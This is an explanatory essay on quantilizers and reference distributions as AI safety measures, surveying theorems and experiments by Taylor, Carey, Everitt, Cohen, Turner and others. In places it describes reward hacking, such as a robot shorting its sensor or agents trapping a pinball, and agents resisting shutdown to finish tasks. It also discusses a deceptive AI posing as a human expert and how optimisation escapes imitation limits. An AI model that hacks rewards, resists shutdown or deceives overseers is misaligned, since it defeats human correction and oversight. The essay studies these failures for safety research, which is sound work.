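Inferences can also be consistent without being accurate. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* discusses a related axiomatic argument by the mathematician Imre Csiszár and remarks that none of the theorems seem to imply that inferences obeying the axioms will be reliable. This objection has less force against a sampler that the designers build themselves, because the sampler isn't estimating an unknown distribution. The axioms then serve as design requirements that keep unrelated choices from affecting each other and stop the reference from depending on the order in which engineers did the calculation.

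### What conditioning on an average does

A theorem about large samples gives the reference a concrete meaning. In *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, Van Campenhout and Cover (1981) consider independent draws from a uniform distribution over the numbers 1 to m. They prove that as the number of draws grows, the distribution of the first draw, given the average of all the draws, approaches the maximum-entropy distribution with that average.

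The die example shows how quickly this can happen. The table lists the chance of each face on the first toss of a fair die, given that the average of all the tosses is 4.5.

| Spots on the first toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tosses | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10 tosses | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| Limit (maximum entropy) | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

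The proof replaces the fair die with an exponentially tilted one, whose faces have probabilities proportional to e^(tx), where x is the number of spots. This multiplies the probability of a whole sequence by a factor that depends only on the sequence's total. Sequences with the same total therefore keep their relative probabilities, so the distribution of the first toss given the total does not change. If t is chosen so that the tilted die has mean 4.5, a long run averaging 4.5 is unremarkable, and learning that the run had this average gives almost no information about the first toss. Given that average, the first toss therefore has almost the same distribution as a toss of the tilted die, which is the maximum-entropy distribution with mean 4.5. *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers* (Vasicek, 1980) proves the companion result for the frequencies in the whole sequence.

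If the draws come from some other distribution, Van Campenhout and Cover obtain that distribution multiplied by an exponential factor, so the result still depends on the starting weights. Their theorem also requires an exponential factor that produces the required average, which may not exist when the starting distribution has tails heavier than exponential. Both conditions are open to doubt for a model of human traders, but neither is a problem for a designer who chooses the weights and samples from a finite list.

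For that designer, the theorem means that the maximum-entropy reference describes how an agent with no skill and no aims behaves when its average cost happens to meet the target. If such an agent chooses blindly from the list a great many times in each run, and we discard every run whose average cost misses the target, the choices in the remaining runs follow the reference.

### An explicit reference

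This reference has an explicit formula, so for a list of moderate size, designers can calculate the probability of every action and the mean of the stated cost without the approximation error of a model trained on human behaviour. The formula also makes the reference easy to adjust. In the 100-action example, designers can halve the mean by raising λ from 1.69 to 2.40, which lowers the cap from 0.2 to 0.1.

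An inspector can check the list for actions whose assigned cost is too low, correct those costs and solve for λ again. The inspection is worth doing carefully, because if one of the 90 actions listed at cost 0 really has a cost of 1, the true mean is about 0.031 instead of 0.02, and the cap becomes 0.31.

The method also needs no human data, so it can cover tasks that no person has done, and it does not copy people's bad habits. However, all the information about what is dangerous has to come from the action list, the weights and the stated costs.

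### Quantilizing over a uniform distribution

The closest published result on performance has no mean constraint. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In corrupt states, the reward the agent observes differs from the true one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

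Their quantilizer explores at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, goes there and stays. The theorem makes three main assumptions. First, at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, where q is a number of states rather than a top fraction. Second, the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. Third, high rewards are plentiful. For every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half the states, for example, must have a true reward of at least 1/2.

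At least (1 − δ)|S| states then pass the threshold. In the worst case all the corrupt states are among them and are worth nothing, while the others are worth exactly δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|). With it, the agent's long-run regret per step, meaning how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, is at most

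1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06, and if 1% are, it is 0.19. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1, and so can one that tries to infer the true reward from it.

Half of this bound comes from Taylor's cap on the density ratio. With 0.1% of states corrupt, the best threshold is 0.968, and at least 3.2% of the states pass it. So no state becomes more than about 32 times as likely as under the uniform distribution, and the chance of landing in a corrupt state rises from 0.1% to at most 3.2%. The other half comes from accepting rewards as low as 0.968.

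Everitt and colleagues also tested the quantilizer on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles. Each goal tile gave a reward of 0.9 and each empty tile gave 0.1, while one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.03 or less. The quantilizer averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 with four goal tiles, between 0.50 and 0.62 with two, and between 0.05 and 0.38 with one, depending on its threshold. Choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would give 0.72, 0.60 and 0.45, so the quantilizer did about as well as expected except with one goal tile. The grid breaks the assumption that high rewards are plentiful, which makes the improvement over Q-learning more encouraging.

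The same experiment shows that a uniform reference relies on good options outnumbering corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues think this is plausible when an agent could seize control of its own reward signal, because doing so may take a very deliberate sequence of steps that random choice would rarely produce. But many useful achievements also take a deliberate sequence of steps. The assumption that the agent can stay in any state is demanding too. They prove a version without it, but the bound can be very weak when the agent has to keep travelling between rewards, and they describe the general agent as unsuitable for practical use. They spread probability over states because spreading it over actions or policies can fail.

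A mean constraint could improve on the uniform reference where designers have some idea of which states are suspect. If they give 10% of the states a cost of 1 and the rest a cost of 0, then fix the mean cost at 0.02, each suspect state becomes a fifth as likely as under the uniform reference. For a fixed top fraction, the cap on the agent's chance of choosing a given suspect state also falls to a fifth. Corrupt states that nobody suspected would become slightly more likely.

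Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal written for AI Safety Camp, also allows a uniform reference in simple applications. Kolb treats quantilization as conditioning, where the agent samples from the reference distribution given that the total reward exceeds a threshold. To make this easier to train, he replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, which produces a quantilizer as the curve steepens and an exponential tilt as the threshold rises far above any achievable reward. He does not constrain the mean of any cost, but his formulation fits well with a maximum-entropy reference. One could start from a uniform distribution, condition on an average cost, and then condition on a high score.

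### When the averages come from people

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, takes its fixed means from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people value from what they do. In Ziebart's method, the designers choose features of a trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions), such as a driver's distance travelled or number of turns. They measure the average of each feature in the demonstrations, and the method finds the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories with those averages. When actions have predictable effects, its form is

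P(τ) = e^(θ·f(τ)) / Z,

where f(τ) lists the features of trajectory τ and θ gives each feature a weight. A computer adjusts the weights until the predicted averages match the measured ones.

Suppose drivers can choose among three routes with 0, 1 and 2 toll bridges, and cross 0.5 bridges on average. The maximum-entropy probabilities are 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12, and each extra bridge multiplies the probability by 0.43. The weight on bridges is the natural log of this factor, −0.83, which we interpret under this method as how much the drivers dislike them.

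With this distribution as its reference, a quantilizer would have an expected hidden cost of at most 1/q times the drivers' own, provided that the hidden cost is a weighted sum of the chosen features. The mean hidden cost is then the same under the fitted distribution as under the drivers' own behaviour, even if nobody knows the weights. A budget set by the designers lacks this guarantee. The guarantee fails if the hidden cost depends on the features in some other way. For example, damage might occur only on the route with two bridges. The fitted distribution gives that route a probability of 12%, but drivers who average 0.5 bridges might take it on a quarter of their trips or never.

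## The case for a reference learned from trusted behaviour

A reference learned from the drivers' actual trips would avoid this problem. Ziebart's method keeps only the drivers' averages, whereas a learned reference is meant to copy the whole distribution, so it would give the two-bridge route the same probability as the drivers do. Taylor suggested such a reference when she proposed quantilizers, and Carey later developed a theory of it and tested it on three games.

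### Restrictions nobody wrote down

Human behaviour follows many rules that nobody thinks to state. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper describes a system that is asked to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. Doctors do not do this, so it has a tiny probability under a reference learned from doctors, and a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it however well it scores. The same applies to seizing control of resources, or to building a maximiser and handing it the task. A standard objection to agents that accept any good enough result is that they might build a maximiser, since it would easily produce such a result.

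A maximum-entropy reference makes a harmful action as likely as a harmless one if the designers overlook the harm. A reference learned from human behaviour makes that action rare if people rarely take it, whether because of conscience, law, habit or lack of skill.

Past behaviour also provides evidence about risk. If traders have made a million independent trades without causing a crash, the chance of a crash per trade is probably below 3 in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer drawing from the same distribution would then cause a crash with probability at most 3 in 10,000 per trade. Designers have no such evidence for a distribution they have just invented.

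### The robust reward problem

Carey calls his formal version of this situation a robust reward problem. It has four parts: a set of actions, an explicit reward U (the proxy utility), a set of possible implicit rewards I, and a distribution D over actions taken from human demonstrations. The true value of an action is U(a) + I(a). A negative I(a) is a hidden cost and a positive one is a hidden benefit. The agent knows U and D but not I, and it looks for the strategy with the best worst case among all the implicit rewards that satisfy

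Σ D(a)I(a) ≥ −k.

Demonstrations are "k-adequate" if their hidden loss averages at most k. Intuitively, a teacher may leave something out of the instructions only if the demonstrations show it. The best strategy depends on how large hidden losses and gains can be.

| Possible hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected value |
|---|---|---|
| At most b, with no lower limit | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's mean U − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
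| At least −h, with no upper limit | Maximising or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest U − h, or mean U under D − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | Mean U under D − k |

Suppose human traders choose among the four trading plans from the first section according to the plans' reference probabilities. No plan has a hidden benefit, and the traders' hidden cost averages at most 2.

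| Fraction q | Expected profit | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (always the crash plan) | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 (imitation) | 11 | 2 | 9 |

The best fraction q here is 0.1. Imitation would give the best guarantee if the traders' hidden cost could average 7, and always taking the most profitable plan would give the best guarantee if that cost averaged at most 0.5. Designers therefore need some idea of how good the demonstrators are before they choose q.

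If no hidden cost can exceed 30 but hidden benefits have no ceiling, maximising guarantees 90 − 30 = 60, while the 0.05-quantilizer guarantees only 60 − 30 = 30. This quantilizer never holds an index fund, and large hidden benefits from holding one could make the traders' average look acceptable even if the crash and merger plans each had a hidden cost of 30. If a hidden cost could reach 500, imitation would be the better choice, with a guarantee of 9.

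If hidden costs and benefits are unbounded, any departure from D can be disastrous. A strategy that differs from D must take some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. If the first action has a huge hidden cost and the second has a hidden benefit that cancels it in the demonstrators' average, that average stays the same, but the strategy's expected loss can be arbitrarily large.

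Hidden benefits matter a lot for human demonstrations, because people do a lot of good that no score measures. If a hospital ranks nurses' shifts by the number of patients seen, the top tenth may contain the shifts in which nobody stopped to comfort a frightened patient. With q = 0.1, the term b(1 − q)/q lowers the guarantee by nine times the largest possible hidden benefit.

### Carey's three experiments

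Carey tested quantilizers on three games, giving the agent a reward that differed from the true one in each.

| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Duration plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
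| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The experimenter played Mountain Car himself. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, he and a student volunteer recorded the demonstrations in about four hours. The pinball demonstrations came from an existing dataset of human play. To build each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept a top fraction ranging from 0.5 to 0.01, and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves. He compared the results with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the proxy.

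The quantilizers beat the optimiser on true reward in all three games, but they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with larger fractions did not.

The theory suggests a different pattern. Quantilizing has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three games with an upper limit on hidden reward. Quantilizing probably succeeded in Hopper partly because players who leaned further forward also tended to do better, so ranking by lean picked out better demonstrations. The amount of data may matter too. The top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network that learns from four demonstrations is unlikely to play well.

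The Hopper agent also departed from the theory by using the average of the movements its network predicted at each joint, instead of sampling one. It could therefore make movements that no player had made. Its success is better evidence for training on the best demonstrations than for the cap on the density ratio.

### Language models as references

Collecting thousands of demonstrations for every task would be slow. A language model trained to predict human text already approximates a distribution over what people write, including their plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests prompting such a model with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task, sampling several plans and returning the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling with a language model as the reference. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends using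 a base model, which has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, but expects it to perform too poorly in practice.

The reference must also spread its probability over a range of actions. An excellent predictor of one person might give a single action a probability of 99.9%. A 0.01-quantilizer would then take that action at least 90% of the time, whatever its score. Learning from many people would give the quantilizer more actions to choose from, provided designers trust all of them.

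*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes quantilizers among designs that might prevent failures that overseers cannot detect during training. The hope is that exploiting a flaw in the reward takes more optimisation pressure than doing the task properly. For a learned reference, this requires good answers to be far more common than exploits. Wahi notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its probability under the base model and the number of draws. If 5% of answers are good and 1 in 100,000 is an exploit, 50 draws will include a good answer 92% of the time and an exploit about 0.05% of the time. With 100,000 draws, the chance of including an exploit rises to 63%.

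### What research on best-of-N sampling adds

Recent work on best-of-N sampling analyses how often the reference produces good answers and how accurate the scores are on the answers it usually gives. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure scoring error by ε², the average squared difference between the score and the true reward over answers drawn from the reference. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is under the reference, so the average squared error of the selected answer is at most Nε², and its average error is at most ε√N. With ε = 0.02, the limit on average error is 0.1 for 25 draws and 1 for 2,500 draws, and a limit of 1 guarantees nothing if rewards run from 0 to 1.

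More draws also make it likelier that a good answer is among them. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy by at most about

C·ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N,

once N is large enough. C is the coverage coefficient, the density ratio between the ideal policy and the reference, averaged under the ideal policy. If a share s of the reference's answers are correct, and the ideal policy draws from these in the same proportions, then C = 1/s. A reference that is right 5% of the time has a coefficient of 20.

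Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall below ε√C/4 in the worst case, so better selection cannot make up for a reference that rarely produces good answers.

This is a strong argument against a uniform reference over text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. Even if a billion billion of them were good answers, C would be about 10^76. Limiting the average harm would not help much, because gibberish is harmless. A maximum-entropy reference would need another constraint, or starting weights, that favoured sensible text, and a language model is one way to supply them.

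There is also a theoretical explanation for why language models do better. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how often an answer drawn from the training data is at least N times as likely in the data as in the model. It proves that, if the data contain good answers, keeping this frequency low is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. It also proves that training a model to predict the next token tends to keep the frequency low. A model trained on competent people's work should therefore rarely give far too little probability to what those people do. Safety instead requires that the model not give too much probability to what they avoid.

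Experiments confirm that drawing more samples can eventually make answers worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled answers from a small Llama model and selected among them with a reward model, a network trained to predict how good an answer is. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On a harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

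To reduce this problem, Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the Llama model. They subtract this network's prediction error, which is large for unusual answers, from the score. With 512 draws, accuracy was then 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on the harder set. When they ignored the score and chose the most typical of the 512 answers, accuracy was 80.3% and 22.1%. On the harder problems, resemblance to the reference's usual answers was a much better guide than the score.

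But a good reference does not make up for a bad score. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 answers per GSM8K problem from one model, Phi-3-Mini, and tried four reward models. Depending on the reward model, accuracy ranged from 5.6% lower to 13.1% higher than with a single answer. They also propose a different selection rule, under which an answer's density ratio grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so the ratio is bounded because scores are. With this rule, performance never falls below a fixed level, however many answers one draws.

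Another option is to stop at the right number of draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under its assumptions, true reward changes direction at most once as the number of draws grows. If it rises and then falls, designers can look for the peak, but they need some true scores to find it. Those scores are easy to get for school mathematics but not for harms that nobody has noticed.

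All these tests used small models on ordinary tasks, where a failure is just a poor answer. They support Taylor's concern that a score becomes unreliable on answers the reference rarely produces, but they do not measure how often a language model's rare answers would be dangerous.

### Whether power always costs safety

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilizing gains power only by making unusual actions more likely, and so gives up safety at the same rate. A model that imitates a good person is unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in human behaviour. The post also argues that the method requires too much sampling for what it achieves. A 0.01-quantilizer needs about 100 draws to gain 6.6 bits of optimisation, and each further bit doubles the number of draws.

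The two rates can differ because the factor of 1/q is only an upper limit on the increase in harm. If dangerous plans score no better than others, selection doesn't make them more likely. Even if they score best, they may start out much rarer than useful ones. When 1 plan in 100 is excellent and 1 in a million is catastrophic, a 0.01-quantilizer can choose an excellent plan almost every time and a catastrophic one at most once in 10,000 choices.

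The objection is more convincing for tasks people have never managed. Marklund and colleagues argue that the great promise of superintelligence is doing things humans do not know how to do, which requires rewarding outcomes. Under imitation, an agent is instead judged by whether its actions resemble human ones. If the only plans that work have a probability of one in a billion under the reference, a quantilizer must use a fraction so small that its guarantee is nearly worthless.

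One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* replies that, on tasks that need only mild selection, quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimise without a model to sample from, not safer than the model itself. The commenter also suggests training a second model on the selected outputs, to avoid drawing hundreds of samples each time.

### Untrustworthy characters

A language model learns from many kinds of people, and a prompt may not pick out the right kind. The post points out that asking for a good person's plan may produce the plan of someone who merely thinks he is good. Asking for an exceptionally capable person's plan is riskier, and selecting the best of many samples might favour something that is not human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. If one sample in 1,000 came from such an AI and its plans scored highest, a 0.01-quantilizer would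 choose them 10% of the time.

The commenter who defended quantilizers thinks the danger that the training distribution is unsafe to begin with matters more than the statistical trade-off. Designers could train the reference only on the behaviour of people they have reason to trust, but they would then have far less data.

Another commenter suggests asking only for the work of a fairly good biologist and training the model on its own outputs, so that the work it produces for this request gradually improves. The commenter hopes this gradual path will avoid a sudden jump from human to non-human characters. The post's author doubts this, since a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system. Repeated training also weakens the original cap. If each round keeps the better half of the outputs, after ten rounds an action could become 1,024 times as likely as it was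 at the start.

### Why closeness to an imitator may not be enough

A quantilizer draws from a model of its demonstrators, so errors in the model matter even if the demonstrators are entirely trustworthy. If the model gives each action at most r times the probability that the demonstrators give it, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most r/q times theirs. If the model gives any probability to an action the demonstrators would never take, no finite r satisfies this condition, and the bound gives no guarantee.

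In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a serious problem for capable agents. They criticise the common practice of fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning while limiting its KL divergence from the base model. Training the imitator makes its KL divergence from the person small, but this divergence is averaged only over actions the person takes. If the person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, the divergence is only about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

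Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every program that could have produced the person's behaviour, giving more weight to shorter programs. For each program that fits the person, there is a longer one that behaves identically until some simple event happens for the first time, and pursues reward from then on. Both programs fit the past data equally well, because the event has not happened yet. If the reward-seeking program is Δ bits longer, its weight is 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Once the event occurs, an agent can switch to a near-optimal policy while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays at about Δ bits, however long the agent keeps acting.

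More data helps very little, because it rules out only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A quantilizer that draws from this imitator has some protection that a limit on KL divergence does not provide. If the switch is 14 bits long, the imitator might give it a probability of about 1 in 16,000. An agent with a KL limit of 14 bits could switch every time, while a 0.01-quantilizer choosing among whole courses of action would switch at most 0.6% of the time. But 0.6% is still too much relative to a person who would never switch, because the guarantee would then allow no switching at all.

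Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and received more reward when the student's replies were more positive in tone. Its total KL divergence from the base model could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. An empty reply from the student earned a middling reward, so the agents tended to keep both sides silent. Most of their KL divergence came at the start, after which staying silent added almost none. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the base model better than the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

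A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent switch completely to a behaviour that the base model produces only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. Their estimate is a guess about the data, and the silent teacher was rude rather than dangerous. The experiment did not test whether high-reward policies are generally simple, as the theory assumes. But it shows that an agent with a modest KL budget can behave nothing like a normal teacher.

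The proposed solution, a pessimistic imitator, keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If three models put a trader's chance of provoking a crash at 0.001, 0.0001 and 0, it uses 0. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as one of the models is correct, no action gets more probability than the person gives it. A quantilizer could use these reduced probabilities as its reference, still ranking actions by proxy utility, and ask for help if the probabilities add up to less than q. Then r would be at most 1, so the original 1/q guarantee would hold relative to the person.

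In theory, requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that staying this close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

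## The case that no reference distribution is enough

Some critics object to quantilizing with any reference distribution. They argue that it amounts to maximising with a short output, that it favours keeping options open just as a maximiser does, and that its limits disappear once the agent acts repeatedly or hands its task to another system. Each argument is much stronger against some references than against others.

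### A maximiser with a short output

In a post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, the user itaibn0 argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimiser with limited output. An output of n bits can pick out one of 2^n strategies, so the limit is log₂(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 30 bits for q of one in a billion. The user counts this as a defeat for quantilizers because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were generally dissatisfied with the idea.

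The proof compares the two agents' scores on the proxy utility. It treats strategies as strings of bits, which can include computer programs. The limited optimiser would choose the best strategy that n bits can describe. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) strings of at most n bits, so under a uniform reference over these strings, this strategy has a probability above 2^(−(n+1)). A quantilizer with q = 2^(−(n+1)) fills its top fraction before it passes this strategy in the ranking, so it never chooses anything worse.

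If the reference also includes longer strings, an n-bit strategy must still have a probability of about 2^(−n). This is plausible when strategies work like programs. Suppose the first n bits of a long random string make the agent type a program into another computer and then switch itself off. The remaining bits have no effect, so one random string in 2^n carries out this plan. If overheads take c extra bits, a quantilizer with q = 2^(−(n+c)) does at least as well as an optimiser limited to n bits.

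The limited optimiser can also match the quantilizer. A short pseudo-random program can generate a numbered list of strategies drawn from the reference. If q is 0.01, the first 1,024 strategies have a 99.997% chance of including at least one from the top 1%, and its number fits in ten bits. The optimiser outputs this number with a fixed command to regenerate the list and carry out that strategy. The first top-1% strategy on the list is a fair draw from the top 1%, so on average it scores as well as the quantilizer's choice.

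The overheads matter because each extra bit doubles 1/q. A q of 0.01 corresponds to 6.6 bits, which is too few for a useful program. With an overhead of 100 bits, the proof matches a 6.6-bit optimiser to a quantilizer with q of about 2^(−107), so we learn little about a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The equivalence is informative only when the agent needs a tiny q to do anything useful.

The cost guarantee also survives the equivalence. If the limited optimiser's strategy has a reference probability of at least 2^(−(n+c)), its hidden cost is at most 2^(n+c) times the mean hidden cost under the reference distribution. The quantilizer has the same kind of guarantee, and both guarantees are worthless if useful strategies are too rare.

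How rare successful actions are depends on the reference. One reply to the argument uses the example of a humanoid robot that has to make coffee. Almost all random motor commands leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer with a uniform reference needs a very small q. But if the reference is people steering the robot with a joystick, and they succeed about half the time, a quantilizer that samples from the top quarter of their attempts should do better than they do. It is equivalent to an imitator of people combined with an optimiser that outputs only two bits, which select among things that people might do.

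A short program can be unlikely under a learned reference. Suppose a dangerous 20-bit program has the highest proxy utility. Under the broad measure that the proof assumes, its probability is about 2^(−20), or one in a million, so a quantilizer with q = 2^(−20) always runs it. If the reference is instead learned from people who type this program only once in 10^12 attempts, the same quantilizer runs it at most about once in a million choices.

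A maximum-entropy reference over strings keeps the broad measure. The mean constraint makes a string of cost c less likely than a zero-cost one by a factor of e^(−λc), which has the same effect as making it λc/ln 2 bits longer. In the earlier example with 100 actions, λ was 1.69, so a cost of 1 had the same effect as only 2.4 extra bits. The constraint does not penalize a dangerous program whose cost nobody has noticed. The argument is therefore a serious objection to a maximum-entropy reference over strings, but a weak one to a reference learned from people.

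### The preference for open options

An agent can achieve many goals more easily if it stays switched on and keeps its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that quantilizers with a uniform reference tend to stay switched on and keep their options open, as maximisers do.

Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser survives under four of them, because only two assign the 10 to death. In their terms, survival is power-seeking because a living player can still reach more than one outcome. The table shows what a quantilizer with a uniform reference does.

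| Fraction q | Orders that make survival likelier than death | Orders that make death likelier | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (maximiser) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 (random choice) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The general theorem concerns a finite set C of options, each of which gives every outcome some probability. A and B are two groups of options within C. B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping outcomes in pairs that each turn A into part of B and leave the other copies in place. In Pac-Man, survival contains two copies of death, because one can swap death with the cherry or with the apple. The theorem has three conditions:

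- The reference is uniform over C.
- Each of the n swaps turns C into itself.
- The quantilizer ranks options by expected utility.

We can reassign any utility function's values among the outcomes. For every q, of all possible reassignments, those that make the quantilizer likelier to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to 1. The same proposition covers best-of-k sampling from a uniform reference and exponential tilts of that reference, so these forms of mild optimisation don't avoid the problem.

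In the Pac-Man example, the chance of survival averaged over the six orders is two-thirds for every q, even q = 1, when the agent chooses at random instead of optimising. The uniform reference is enough to produce the tendency, because two of the three listed outcomes involve survival.

The result also depends on what the reference is uniform over. Turner and Tadepalli consider a moment in the game Montezuma's Revenge when the player has five possible moves, and suppose that four of them lead to death. An agent whose goals concern the moves themselves would tend to choose a fatal move, whereas an agent whose goals concern later outcomes would tend to stay alive. Turner and Tadepalli regard the first agent as less worrying but also less useful.

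The proof requires a uniform reference so that swapping outcomes changes neither the reference nor the cut-off for the top fraction. For other references, Turner and Tadepalli only conjecture that the result holds if every option in B is at least as probable as every option in A.

A reference that favours A can reverse the tendency. Suppose the ghost is replaced with an order to shut down, which the agent can accept or can resist in order to finish one of two tasks. Suppose also that people accept 98% of the time and resist 1% of the time for each task. A 0.1-quantilizer drawing from their behaviour accepts with probability at least 80% under each of the six ways its utilities can rank the three outcomes. But a 0.01-quantilizer always takes the outcome with the highest utility, so it resists under four of the six rankings, as a maximiser would. The learned reference protects reliably only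 while q is large compared with the probability of resisting.

A maximum-entropy reference can have the same probabilities if the designers give resistance a cost of 1 and acceptance a cost of 0, then fix the mean cost at 0.02. If they forget to give resistance a cost, all three outcomes are equally likely and the theorem applies. The proof works for any reference that the swaps leave unchanged, including a maximum-entropy reference whenever the swapped options have equal costs and weights.

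Researchers disagree about how worrying the theorem should be. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises an earlier theorem by Turner and other colleagues, which also counts reassigned goals. He objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, so what it would do under reassigned goals is little evidence of how it will behave. He also argues that keeping options open is far from disempowering humanity, since an agent could use its options to benefit people or save the whales. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that anyone will build a dangerous power-seeking AI.

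Thorstad also describes a decision problem called Dreamland, in which a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state. An agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. The theorem's reasoning implies that most goals now favour entering Dreamland. If agents would enter, adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If they would instead recognise that the states are much alike and value them about equally, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents do.

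For a quantilizer, though, the number of states matters even if the agent values them all equally. If designers split shutdown into 98 harmless states and keep the two ways of resisting, a uniform reference gives shutdown a probability of 98%. A 0.1-quantilizer then accepts shutdown at least 80% of the time, as it did with the learned reference.

### Many choices in a row

The basic guarantee covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each of T choices separately, the caps of 1/q multiply:

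π(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ p(a₁, …, a_T)/q^T.

With q = 0.1 and T = 6, a sequence of actions can become a million times as likely as it is under the reference.

Suppose a plant has six safety checks, and an accident happens only if the agent skips all six. The reference skips each check 10% of the time, independently of the others, so it causes an accident once in a million runs. Skipping scores best because it saves time, so a 0.1-quantilizer that treats each check as a separate choice skips all six every time. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

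The danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of choices. If the harm from each choice is separate and the harms add up, the factors do not multiply. For example, if every skipped check causes a little damage of its own, the quantilizer does ten times as much damage as the reference, however many checks there are. Taylor analysed a case of this kind.

One remedy is to quantilize once over complete six-step plans, which keeps the chance of an accident to at most 1 in 100,000. But the agent loses most of its ability to select good actions. A plan that takes a one-in-ten action at every step has a reference probability of one in a million, so a 0.1-quantilizer would choose it with probability at most 1 in 100,000, even if it were the best plan available.

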